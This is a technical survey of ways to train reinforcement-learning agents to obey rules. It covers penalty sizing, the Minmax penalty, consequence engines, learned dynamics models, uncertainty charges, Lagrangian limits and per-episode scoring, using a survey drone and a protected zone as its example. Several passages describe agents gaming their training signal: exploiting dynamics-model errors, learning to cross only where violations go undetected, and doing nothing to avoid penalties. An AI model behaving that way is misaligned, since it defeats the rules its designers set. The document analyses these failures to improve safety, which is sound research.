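Massiani and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that a large enough finite penalty can still act as a prohibition when the run continues after a violation, because discounting limits the reward the agent can collect afterwards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the worst-case calculation requires a single penalty above 100/γ^H*, where H* is the delay in steps. That is about 111 for a delay of ten steps and 273 for 100 steps, exactly 100 more than if a violation ended the run.

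A penalty above 12 would deter the drone if 12 were the most it could ever gain by crossing. The designer has to know that maximum for every situation the drone might meet. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives a worked example in which an agent has to interrupt its task to rescue people from drowning. An algorithm computed the smallest weight on moral rewards, relative to task rewards, at which the best policy always behaves ethically. The required weight rose to 3.56 when the guarantee had to cover every state, because in one state the agent is about to reach its goal and has to turn back.

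Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. One of their reasons is the work of tuning. In an example where half of a neural network's parameters had to be removed, finding the right penalty took seven full training runs. Another reason is that some requirements have no correct penalty. They construct a problem in which every penalty below 1 leads to a violation and every penalty above 1 leads to excessive caution, while the best permitted solution lies between these two outcomes.

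That second objection is weaker when the rule is an outright ban and a penalty applies to each violation, because a 2021 theorem by Massiani and colleagues guarantees, under its assumptions, that a large enough penalty exists. Ramirez and colleagues also exempt classical methods that penalise only violations. But their third objection, about accountability, applies fully to the drone. If an engineer lowers its penalty from 10 points to 7, the 8-point shortcut becomes worth taking, although the encoded rule is unchanged and the edit looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues would rather state a limit on violations openly and train the agent to meet it.

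Another remedy is to score any violation as if it had ended the mission. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) does this with a monitor that, after a violation, holds the reward at a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the run, even if the agent could continue, as a self-driving car could after running a red light. This restores the condition that the proof of Thomas and colleagues relies on. However, once the car has run one red light, it earns the same reward whether or not it stops at the next one. Legal duties continue after a breach, but an agent trained this way may not have learned to follow them then.

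Alcaraz recommends against subtracting violations from the reward at all. His agent estimates future reward and future violations separately. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward, so no amount of reward can offset an additional expected violation. For tasks of limited length, he also advises against discounting violations, so that a later violation counts as much as an immediate one. The weakness of this strict ranking is that it permits no trade-off, however small the risk. If flying gives a drone a one-in-a-million chance of a violation and staying on the ground gives it none, the drone will never take off.

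### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose the Minmax penalty, which the training program can estimate so that no expert has to guess it. They consider tasks without discounting that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting point. That probability may still be well above zero, for instance when a robot starts on slippery ground beside lava. The Minmax penalty is meant to be the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense, whatever the task rewards are.

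Its size depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest average time that the task can take, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The controllability, K, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. It is 1 if every action has a certain effect and approaches 0 as chance takes over. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be just below

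(r_min − r_max) × D / K

or just below r_min, if that is lower. The paper defines K as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, which would make it zero wherever two policies are equally safe. The definition makes sense only if such pairs don't count.

In the paper's simplest example, each move costs 1 point, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. If entering the unsafe state costs no more than any other move, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the task sooner. D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives −2, and any penalty larger than 2 points sends the agent to the goal.

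Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe policies regardless of the task rewards, which seems too strong. Suppose the outcome of every action is certain, D is 10, each step costs 0.01 points and reaching the goal earns 1. The formula gives a penalty of 10.1, but the agent would head for the goal even with no penalty. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough, but not necessarily the smallest one that works.

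Measuring D and K directly would require examining every policy, which is impractical in a large environment. The training program instead uses the state-value estimates that many algorithms already produce. It records the highest and lowest estimates so far and sets the penalty to the difference between them. If the estimates have ranged from −4 to 6, the penalty is 10. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with this penalty.

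The estimate treats K as 1. If chance plays a large part, accidents lower the minimum value, which raises the penalty. Because the program keeps the extremes, the penalty can never fall, so a badly wrong value early in training could leave it permanently too high. The proof covers the exact formula, not this estimate.

In tests on a grid with a lava square, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random, small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the moves became more random. In a harder simulation, a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the run. The estimated penalty cut the failure rate sharply compared with an ordinary algorithm and two that limited violations, but the agent also earned less reward.

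The method applies only to violations that end the task, so it would not cover the drone's crossing. It also does not distinguish between minor and serious violations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest that future work scale the penalty to the severity of the violation.

### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

Massiani and colleagues proved in a 2021 paper that every penalty above the threshold leads to the same result, a policy that avoids failure and is otherwise as good as possible. In theory, an oversized penalty therefore does no harm, but the agent has to find this policy by trial and error during training.

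An agent that is still learning makes many mistakes. Suppose the route to a goal worth 1 point passes some lava, and falling in loses it 1,000. If the agent falls in on 1% of its trips, it loses an average of 10 points per trip, so it scores better by keeping away until it can fall in on fewer than one trip in a thousand. But if it keeps away, it may never get enough practice to become that reliable. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand in their experiments, larger values substantially reduced violations but made the agent slower to learn to earn rewards.

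Large penalties also make it harder for neural networks to estimate returns accurately. A 1% error in estimating a 1,000-point penalty is 10 points, which can exceed the differences in return between good routes. Massiani and colleagues (2025) warn of numerical instability for this reason, although their theory supports making penalties as high as possible.

An agent can also learn to do nothing, since a drone that never takes off never enters the zone. *RLVP* (2026), which sets out design rules for penalties, calls this the inaction trap and says it arises when penalties become the main learning signal. It recommends penalising only concrete actions that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. It also pairs each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative. In its experiments, removing the credit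 made learning slower and less stable. Only the full method, which also included examples of compliant behaviour, reliably combined high task success with almost no violations. A credit needs as much care as a penalty, because a drone that earned points for turning away from the zone could collect them by repeatedly approaching and turning away.

Some recent experiments still rely on penalties chosen by hand. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used penalties of 1 and 1,000 for the simple agents it compared with its own method. For a simulated quadrotor, it started these agents from a policy that could already follow a course, to avoid poor exploration early on.

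Changing the task reward may work better than raising the penalty. Massiani and colleagues illustrated this in 2021 with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned a point only for resting at its target position, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned a point whenever it was near the right altitude, at any speed, the penalty had to rise to 111, because the satellite could collect points while speeding towards failure. Rewarding the drone for photographs it takes while flying too fast to stop before the zone would be an equivalent mistake.

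## How does the agent predict violations, and what if the predictions are wrong?

A penalty for predicted crossings deters the survey drone only if the program predicts the crossings that would actually happen. Designers have four main ways to predict them.

| Method | What it predicts for the drone | Where the prediction comes from | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating candidate actions | Where each possible turn would lead | A simulator that people wrote | Others don't move as the simulator assumes |
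| Learned dynamics model | The next position, then the one after that, and so on | Records of earlier flights | Small errors add up, and unfamiliar situations produce large ones |
| Learned risk estimate | The chance of entering the zone later on | Records of earlier violations | It has few violations to learn from |
| Set-based prediction | Every position that another aircraft could reach | Limits on speed and acceleration | The set grows until it rules out lawful flying |

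### Trying out actions in a simulator

A robot can carry a simulation of itself and its surroundings, and test each action there before acting. The roboticist Alan Winfield calls this mechanism a consequence engine. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu used such a simulation to let a robot choose between actions on ethical grounds. A tracking system first matches the simulated world to the real one, including the people and robots in it. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, the engine typically tests 30 candidate actions, simulates each for ten seconds, and repeats the process every half second. Winfield puts the simulation's reach at about 70 centimetres of motion in his Robohub article *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014).

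The engine only rules out bad actions, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses among the rest. This makes the engine a runtime governor, a component that checks proposed actions before the robot carries them out. Winfield notes that "bad" could mean unsafe, unethical or simply not allowed. If it meant breaking an encoded rule, a training program could use the same forecasts to penalise predicted violations, although Winfield's robots did not learn from their forecasts.

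*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the engine might score a scene in which a person walks towards a hole. A safe outcome scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person, even if that means bumping into them. In tests with small robots standing in for people, the robot diverted a single stand-in every time. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

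Dennis and colleagues then rebuilt the engine in a small grid world, where they could test it with a model checker, which examines every possible run. They proved that a person never falls into the hole if the robot has detected the danger and has a safe path to that person. They couldn't prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The proof covers the engine's choice based on its forecasts, but not the accuracy of those forecasts in a real room.

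Accuracy depends largely on how the engine models other agents. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes experiments in which the engine assumes that others keep their course and speed unless they meet an obstacle. This worked in a corridor with five robots that moved in much that way, and none came too close to the robot with the engine. When two robots with engines met head-on, each predicted that the other would go straight on. In one of five runs, both turned into each other's path and had to shuffle around each other. Frequent new forecasts can also make a robot indecisive. In three of five trials with two "people" in danger, the robot set off towards one and then switched to the other.

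Testing every action also takes time. A later version for humanoid robots tested only a sample of the actions, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, and a sample can miss the only lawful one. The forecasts also cover only a short time. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues object in *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) that consequence engines judge single actions or short plans, whereas small deviations can add up over time. If a rule limited the drone to ten minutes a day over a village, every ten-second forecast might look harmless unless the state included the minutes already used.

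### Learned models and compounding error

A consequence engine needs a hand-written simulator, and an accurate one is hard to write for a drone in gusty wind. The alternative is to learn a dynamics model from flight data. Recent work often uses the term "world model" for a learned model that predicts the effects of actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy trained on such a model's forecasts may not need the model after training, but can keep the biases it learned from those forecasts.

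Because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, errors accumulate. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of 1 centimetre, and the drone's motion enlarges any existing error by 10% per step. After k steps, the error in centimetres is

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ᵏ⁻¹

which is 16 centimetres after 10 steps but nearly 12 metres after 50. Thomas and colleagues mention a further problem: the predicted states may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model becomes less accurate with each step.

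A short prediction horizon limits these errors, but the forecast may end before the violation. The drone that needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second takes five seconds to stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, that is 50 steps, so a ten-step forecast would cover only the first second. The learned estimate of returns can partly make up for this. When a forecast stops short of the zone, the estimated return for its final state may already include the penalty if other forecasts from nearby went on into the zone.

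Training also tends to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that the drone can cut a corner of the zone without entering it, that route earns a high score and the policy learns to take it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a high predicted return with a poor real return as a sign of this "model exploitation". It also warns that a model may fail to account for rare events when its data contain few of them. This is a particular problem for rules, because the drone's new data contain fewer crossings as its compliance improves.

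Optimistic forecasts can also have other causes. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), several planners received fewer points than they had predicted. The gap was 2.05 to 2.19 points with a horizon of 10 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with a horizon of 30. The paper attributes the optimism to the estimate of later returns, which the training method deliberately fits to better-than-average outcomes. It found no evidence that a planner using the model's gradients to refine its plans exploited the model more than planners that only sample plans.

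### Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, step by step

Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization. After the initial random actions, each round of training has six steps:

1. **Collect data.** The current policy runs for one episode in the environment.
2. **Fit several models.** Each is a neural network that predicts the next state and reward as a bell curve, with a mean and a spread. All train on the same data, but they start from different random settings, so they can disagree, especially where data are scarce.
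3. **Set the penalty.** The program puts the lowest and highest rewards so far into the formula for the penalty bound.
4. **Roll the models forward.** The policy acts inside the models for ten steps, which worked slightly better than five.
5. **Penalise predicted violations.** If a predicted state is forbidden, the program gives it a value of −C/(1 − γ), the equivalent single charge.
6. **Update the policy.** The program improves its estimate of returns and then the policy, using batches of 10% recorded and 90% imagined steps.

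Nine-tenths of the steps the policy learns from are therefore imagined. The recorded tenth provides some protection because the rule checker also tests the states the agent actually reached, so a violation the models failed to predict can still lower the score.

Thomas and colleagues considered having the agent search the model for the best sequence of actions at every step, even after training. They rejected this because the search may be too slow to control a robot in real time and ignores rewards beyond the short horizon. Their trained policy acts without using the models, so its actions are not checked against predictions when it is in use.

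### What the safety theorem requires

The proof by Thomas and colleagues concerns an idealised version of the algorithm, in which the dynamics model predicts a set of possible next states instead of one. They call the model calibrated if this set contains the true next state for every state and every action. The agent then computes a worst-case value for each action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over s′ [ max over a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

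Here s is the current state, a is the action and r is the reward. The minimum is over every predicted next state s′, and the maximum is over every action a′ available there. The agent assumes that it will reach the worst predicted state and then act as well as it can. Since the predicted states include the true next state, the worst-case value can't be higher than the true return.

The theorem assumes a calibrated model, a penalty above the bound, and the same limit of H* steps on the delay before a violation. Under these assumptions, if any action in a state has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest worst-case value is safe.

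A penalty above the bound puts the true return of every unsafe action below the threshold of r_min/(1 − γ), and the worst-case value can't be higher than the true return. Any action that reaches the threshold must therefore be safe, and so must the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the drone earns between 0 and 1 point per step, γ is 0.99, and entering the zone ends the mission with a loss of 12 points. The threshold is then 0. If any predicted next position is inside the zone, the worst-case value of the action is at most 1 − 0.99 × 12, or about −10.9, so the action fails the test.

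The condition can therefore fail far from the training data. Where the drone has never flown, the set of predicted positions must be large to be sure of containing the true one, and a large set is likely to include some positions inside the zone. Every action, including turning back, may then score below the threshold, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the best-scoring action is safe. Thomas and colleagues expect this, but think it plausible that states in the data will have an action that meets the threshold. They don't test that claim, and a drone exploring new routes keeps leaving those states.

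The practical algorithm doesn't satisfy the other conditions either. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the mean predictions of the several models as the set. But a handful of points will almost never include the exact position a drone reaches, so such a set isn't strictly calibrated.

The algorithm also averages over the models, while the proof takes the worst case. Suppose four of five models predict that a turn will avoid the zone and return 6 points, and the fifth predicts that it will cross into the zone and return −12. The worst-case return is −12, but the average is 2.4, so the turn looks acceptable on average even though the drone will enter the zone if the fifth model is right. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. The low number of violations in their experiments is therefore evidence for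 the averaging algorithm, whose safety they haven't proved.

### Enclosing every possible movement

Sets that do contain the true outcome can be computed from physical limits instead of data. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) does this for ships. It treats the other vessel as a point with a maximum speed and a maximum acceleration in any direction, and computes every position the point could reach within a given time. It then enlarges this region to cover the hull at every possible heading. The agent's own steering commands are known, so a single path can be simulated for its ship. If the program detects from these sets that a collision is imminent, it starts an emergency manoeuvre.

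This method doesn't require guessing what the other captain intends, so it avoids the mistake of Winfield's two robots. But the sets grow quickly. With a maximum acceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared, the other ship could be up to 90 metres from its projected position after one minute and 360 metres after two. A ship that had to avoid the whole region over a long horizon might have no course left, so the method suits emergencies better than voyage planning.

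The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The limits have to cover what real vessels can do, because a speedboat that exceeds them could leave the predicted region. Krasowski and Althoff assume that their ship observes the other one without measurement error, though a larger predicted region could cover such errors. They also consider only two vessels, which rules out conflicting duties, a problem that prediction could not resolve.

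### Charging for uncertainty

An ordinary learned model can also become more cautious where it has little data. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method they call CAP. Despite its name, CAP doesn't subtract a penalty from the reward. It sets a limit on the expected total cost of a policy's violations and makes each action appear more costly when the model's prediction is uncertain:

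charged cost = predicted cost + κ × uncertainty

The weight κ (kappa) sets the size of the charge. A turn the model predicts is harmless can therefore still use up much of the drone's allowance if the drone has rarely tried it.

The proof applies when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The uncertainty of an action in a given state is then

u = √[ (S / 8n) × ln(4SA / δ) ]

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is how often the data contain that action in that state, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Four times as much data halves the uncertainty. In the theory, the weight isn't adjustable: it is γ times a bound on the total cost that could follow. Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any policy that stays within the limit after this charge also does so in the real environment. If training lasts K rounds, putting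 K inside the logarithm extends the guarantee to every policy that training produces along the way.

The guarantee requires a very large charge. On a grid with 64 squares and four possible moves, where each step costs at most 1 point, γ is 0.99 and δ is 5%, the total future cost could reach 100 points. A move that the agent has tried 100 times would carry a charge of about 88 points, and the charge would fall to 1 point only after nearly 800,000 tries. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical charge may leave no policy that satisfies the limit.

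In practice, they use a smaller charge and adjust κ after every episode:

new κ = old κ + α × (measured cost − limit)

The learning rate α controls the size of the adjustment. With a limit of 5 and α at 0.1, an episode with a cost of 8 raises κ by 0.3, and one with a cost of 3 lowers it by 0.2. On grids, the uncertainty is 1/√n, and for simulated robots with continuous movement it is the largest spread any model predicts. In 100 simulated grid worlds, no policy exceeded the limit during training. Ma and colleagues present this as confirmation of their theory, but the experiment used the adjusted charge, which the proof doesn't cover.

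CAP is a poor fit for an outright ban, which would set the limit at zero. Under the theory, every action carries some penalty however often the agent has tried it, so no policy could meet that limit. The adjustable κ could also never fall, because the measured cost can't be less than zero. A limit above zero avoids both problems, but it applies to the average cost, so a limit of 0.1 crossings per flight would allow the drone to enter the zone on one flight in ten.

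### Is an uncertain action a dangerous one?

Penalising uncertainty helps only if the model is uncertain where violations happen. In the workshop paper *Learning from World Feedback*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) tested this with a simulated robot crossing a ten-metre arena with twelve obstacles, some of them moving. Without an uncertainty penalty, the robot collided in 26% of runs. When the planner penalised plans on which several models disagreed, the collision rate rose to 34%. The robot kept to places where its motion was easy to predict, and some of these were narrow corridors with moving obstacles.

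This experiment shows that uncertainty can't replace a prediction of the violation itself. It doesn't refute CAP, because CAP adds its uncertainty penalty to a penalty for predicted violations, while Wang's planner used only uncertainty and the distance to the goal.

Wang also trained a small network on past collisions to estimate the probability of a collision from the current state and action. Using this estimate cut collisions to 14%. Collisions fell to 1% when Wang penalised plans in which the predicted readings of a laser range sensor showed the robot too close to an obstacle. This penalty still depends on the model because the paper defines it by the predicted readings along each plan, although Wang argues that such signals don't require the model to predict where the robot will be.

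A model's average accuracy was a poor guide to safety. Of four dynamics models, the most accurate had the lowest collision rate, 12%, but the second most accurate had the highest, 38%. Wang limits these conclusions to settings where the robot can't observe everything and a small change in its path can cause a collision. In simpler settings, Wang says, penalties for uncertainty work better. A drone with an uncertain position fix near the edge of a protected zone is closer to the first kind of setting.

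Designers who use a learned risk estimate also have to choose how far ahead it should cover. Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithm with several methods that use such estimates. One of them, Recovery RL, switches to a backup policy when the estimated risk is high, while another, SQRL, rejects the risky action. For one simulated robot, tuning led to a discount factor of 0.6 and a safety threshold of 0.3. If the methods define risk in the usual way, a fall that is certain to happen in two steps has an estimated risk of 0.6², or 0.36, which is above the threshold, but one that is certain to happen in three steps has a risk of only 0.22, which is below it. A warning this short would come far too late for a drone that needs five seconds to stop.

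### Missed crossings and false alarms

Missed violations weaken the penalty's deterrent effect. If the program misses 30% of crossings, the drone's expected penalty falls from 10 to 7 points, which is less than the 8 it gains by taking the shortcut, so training favours crossing. The penalty stops deterring the drone once the program misses more than 20% of crossings. At a 30% miss rate, the penalty would have to exceed 8/0.7, or about 11.4 points, to deter the drone.

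A larger penalty makes up for missed predictions only if the misses are random. Suppose the model predicts every crossing in calm air but none in a strong tailwind, and 30% of crossings happen in a strong tailwind. The overall miss rate is still 30%, but the expected penalty in a strong tailwind is zero, however large the nominal penalty is. If the drone can observe the wind, its policy can learn to cross only in a strong tailwind. The designer therefore needs to know the miss rate for each kind of situation. In a simulator, the training program can also check the drone's actual positions and penalise any crossing that the model missed.

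False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they penalise the lawful route. If the program misses a fraction m of crossings and raises a false alarm on a fraction f of lawful detours, the shortcut loses 10 × (1 − m) points on average and the detour loses 10 × f. The penalty deters the drone only if the difference is greater than the gain from the shortcut:

10 × (1 − m − f) > 8

If the predictor misses 10% of crossings and raises false alarms on 15% of detours, the left side is 7.5, so the drone does better by crossing. With only one of these errors, the penalty would still be large enough to make the detour the better choice.

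The drone may also avoid false alarms by flying further from the zone than the rule requires. Suppose a false alarm loses it 10 points, and a wider detour prevents false alarms but loses 1 point more than an ordinary detour. The wider detour then scores better on average if more than 10% of ordinary detours trigger a false alarm. Raising the penalty to make up for missed crossings also raises the penalty for every false alarm, and if it is high enough, the drone scores best by staying on the ground.

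As training reduces violations, false alarms make up a larger share of the penalties. Suppose the drone tries to cross on one flight in a thousand, and the program detects 70% of these attempts and raises a false alarm on 1% of lawful flights. In a thousand flights, it will on average raise about ten false alarms and detect 0.7 crossings, so more than nine in ten penalties will be for lawful flights.

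Designers can try to correct the predictions while the agent is in use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating a model's current error from live observations and adjusting the safety estimate to match, since an error can make a safety filter either too cautious or too confident. A drone that turns away unnecessarily breaks no prohibition, but a false alarm can cause a violation when the agent has a duty to act. For example, a stand-on ship breaks its duty to hold its course if it turns to avoid a collision that was never going to happen.

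## Can a limit on violations replace a price on them?

A fixed penalty deters the survey drone only if it exceeds the most the drone could ever gain by crossing the protected zone, and the designer may not know that amount. In constrained training, the designer instead states how many violations are acceptable, and the training program maximises reward within that limit:

maximise the average reward per flight, subject to: average crossings per flight ≤ d

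Here d is the limit, stated openly as Ramirez and colleagues recommend.

### Letting training find the price

The usual way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method. The training program still subtracts a penalty for each violation, but after every batch of flights it adjusts the size of the penalty, λ (lambda), much as CAP adjusts its charge for uncertainty:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured crossings per flight − d)

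The penalty rises while the drone exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, though never below zero. The number η (eta) controls the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ, known as the multiplier, as a learned price of violation. The price therefore remains, but the designer no longer has to choose it.

Suppose d is 0.1, η is 2 and λ starts at 0. The shortcut gains the drone 8 points, and after every adjustment the drone switches to whichever policy now scores best. At first it crosses on every flight, so each batch adds 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 to λ. After five batches λ is 9, and the drone takes the detour. Each batch without a crossing then lowers λ by 0.2, until it drops below 8 and the drone crosses again. From then on, the drone crosses on every flight in one batch out of ten, which averages 0.1 crossings per flight. But if training stops while λ is below 8, the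 final policy crosses on every flight.

Real policies change more gradually, but they can swing in the same way. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the swings to the multiplier lagging behind the agent's behaviour and then overshooting, which makes training alternate between violations and excessive caution. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method converges to the best permitted policy in the limit of infinite data. That guarantee doesn't cover a finite training run or the policies the agent uses during training. This matters most if the agent keeps learning after it leaves the simulator.

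Several remedies come from control engineering. The basic method adjusts the penalty only in response to the accumulated excess over the limit. A method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that push the violation rate up or down and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulated environments.

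Another remedy adds a squared penalty that takes effect before the agent reaches the limit. Under the formula in *CSPO* (2026), the penalty begins when the average is within λ/ρ of the limit, where ρ (rho) is the weight of the squared term. With a limit of 0.5 crossings per flight, λ at 8 and ρ at 40, it would begin at 0.3. But *CSPO* warns that in deep reinforcement learning the multiplier can then grow aggressively and oscillate. The designer therefore often has to tune ρ carefully for each task, although the limit stays fixed.

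Some methods do not use a multiplier. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for constrained training, includes two such methods. Constrained Policy Optimization looks for the small change to the policy that most increases reward while keeping estimated violations within the limit. OnCRPO optimizes reward while the agent is within the limit and switches to reducing violations when the agent exceeds it.

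With an outright ban, the limit is zero, so λ, like κ in CAP, can never fall. λ keeps rising as long as the drone's random exploration takes it into the zone. The Lagrangian method then amounts to an automatic search for a large fixed penalty.

### What an average hides

A drone that crosses the zone ten times on one flight and never on the other 99 averages 0.1 crossings per flight, which meets a limit of 0.1. So does a drone that crosses once on each of ten flights out of 100. A commander who allows at most one crossing on any flight would accept only the second drone. The Lagrangian method subtracts 10λ from each drone's total reward, so the penalty doesn't favour either one.

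Discounting can hide violations too. The version in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* discounts violations as it does rewards. With γ at 0.99, a crossing 100 steps into the flight counts as only 0.37 of a crossing, so a limit of 0.5 would permit one such crossing on every flight.

An average is the right target when violations on different missions can offset each other, as with a limit on long-run power consumption. Harm to people can't be offset this way, because 99 quiet nights don't undo the harm of ten intrusions on a hospital in one night.

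### Scoring each episode before averaging

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether training can enforce a limit in each episode, meaning each complete run of the task. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. They wrote three rules, which they call dilemmas because breaking them was supposed to earn more reward:

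- **No Killing:** the agent must not kill cows, bats or snails, which are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability:** the agent may harvest eight units of wood per game, and each further unit is a violation.
- **Proportional Force:** the agent must not kill a hostile creature that is more than five tiles away.

The Proportional Force rule tested almost nothing, because an agent with no rules broke it only about 14 times in a million steps. It is also a different test from legal proportionality. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it measures distance rather than threat, so an agent violates it by killing a distant creature that is already shooting at it.

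They compared four training methods.

| Method | How it treats violations |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Subtracts 10 points for each one; some versions also end the game at the first or the fourth |
| Fixed weights | Multiplies the 10-point penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10 |
| Lagrangian | Adjusts the penalty to keep the average below 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 per game |
| Per-episode limit | Counts a game's reward only if its violations stay within the limit |

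The per-episode method scores each episode on its own reward and violations, then maximises the average score, called the expected scalarised return. The alternative is to average the reward and violations over all episodes first, then compute one score from those averages. Both orders give the same result when the score is a simple weighted sum, but they differ when the score drops sharply at a limit. If the limit is one crossing and the drone makes ten on one flight out of 100 and none on the others, averaging first gives 0.1 crossings per flight, which is within the limit, so every flight keeps its reward. Scoring first takes away the reward of the flight with ten crossings.

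With a limit of one killing, an agent that earns a reward of 34 in a game scores about 33 if it kills once and about −2 if it kills twice. The agent also observes its running totals, because its best action depends on whether it has already reached the limit.

An agent trained without rules earned an average of 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of its games. The table compares three agents trained on No Killing that earned similar rewards, each over about 2,400 games.

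| Agent | Average reward | Games with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode limit of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent did better than the Lagrangian one, but the difference was roughly 10 games against 31. The Lagrangian agent's limit also applied only to its average, so its training did not require it to stop at one killing in each game.

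The comparison seems unfair to the fixed-weight agent, although Singh and colleagues consider it generous because that agent earned more reward. Killing earns points in this game, and the fixed-weight agent broke the rule nearly twice as often per step as the other two. Part of its bad record in the worst games therefore comes from killing more overall, rather than from spreading the killings unevenly.

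Agents trained on a weighted sum had about the same worst games whether or not they were given the running totals, so the improvement seems to come from the scoring method rather than from the totals alone.

The gap was much wider on Sustainability. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of games, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%. In their worst tenth of games, they averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations respectively. The per-episode agent's two figures can't both describe a single trained agent, because if a tenth of its games contain at least two violations, its worst tenth must average at least two. The figures could be averages over three training runs with very different results, and one run did collapse.

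The per-episode limit had little effect on reward. The per-episode agent scored 2.9 points less than the agent with no rules, and the Lagrangian agent 2.7 less, a difference well within the margin of error. Raising the limit didn't increase average reward, which was 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2 with limits of one, two and four killings, and the worst games got worse. Near-complete compliance reduced reward by 5.2 to 6.2 points, or about 16%, whichever method produced it.

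For an outright ban, the simplest method did almost as well as the most elaborate. With a fixed penalty of 10 points that didn't end the game, the agent killed in about 1% of games and lost 5.2 points of reward. The strictest per-episode agent killed in almost no games but lost 6.2 points. A killing was worth only about 2.5 points, so the 10-point penalty easily outweighed it. Scoring each episode separately matters most when a rule tolerates a few violations, as operational rules may but legal prohibitions seldom do.

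Even then, it guarantees nothing about any one mission, since chance still affects both the policy and the game, as Singh and colleagues point out. Training also still averages the scores. A policy that forfeits one game in 100 but scores 5% higher in the others has a higher average than one that never exceeds the limit, since 0.99 × 1.05 is about 1.04. Their claim that other episodes can't make up for a violating one is therefore too strong.

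### Keeping violations out of the reward

These methods all combine reward and violations into one score at some point. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) keeps separate estimates of future reward and future violations, as Alcaraz's agent does. During training, a program translates the current state and the rules into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover determines whether the rules forbid the action the agent has taken. If they do, the program subtracts a point from the violation record and leaves the game's reward unchanged. The agent has no dynamics model, so its only forecast of later violations is the estimate it learns from this record.

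Neufeld proved that the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. If one policy leads to 0.3 expected violations and another to 0.5, the first scores higher whether the punishment is one point (−0.3 against −0.5) or ten (−3 against −5).

The proof covers only the ranking by violations, and the agent still has to combine that ranking with its task. Neufeld tested two methods of doing this. Under strict priority, reward only decides between actions with equally few expected violations, so the size of the punishment does not matter. The other method multiplies the violation estimate by a weight and adds it to the reward estimate. Multiplying the punishment by ten and dividing the weight by ten gives the same policy, so the designer has to choose a weight instead of a penalty.

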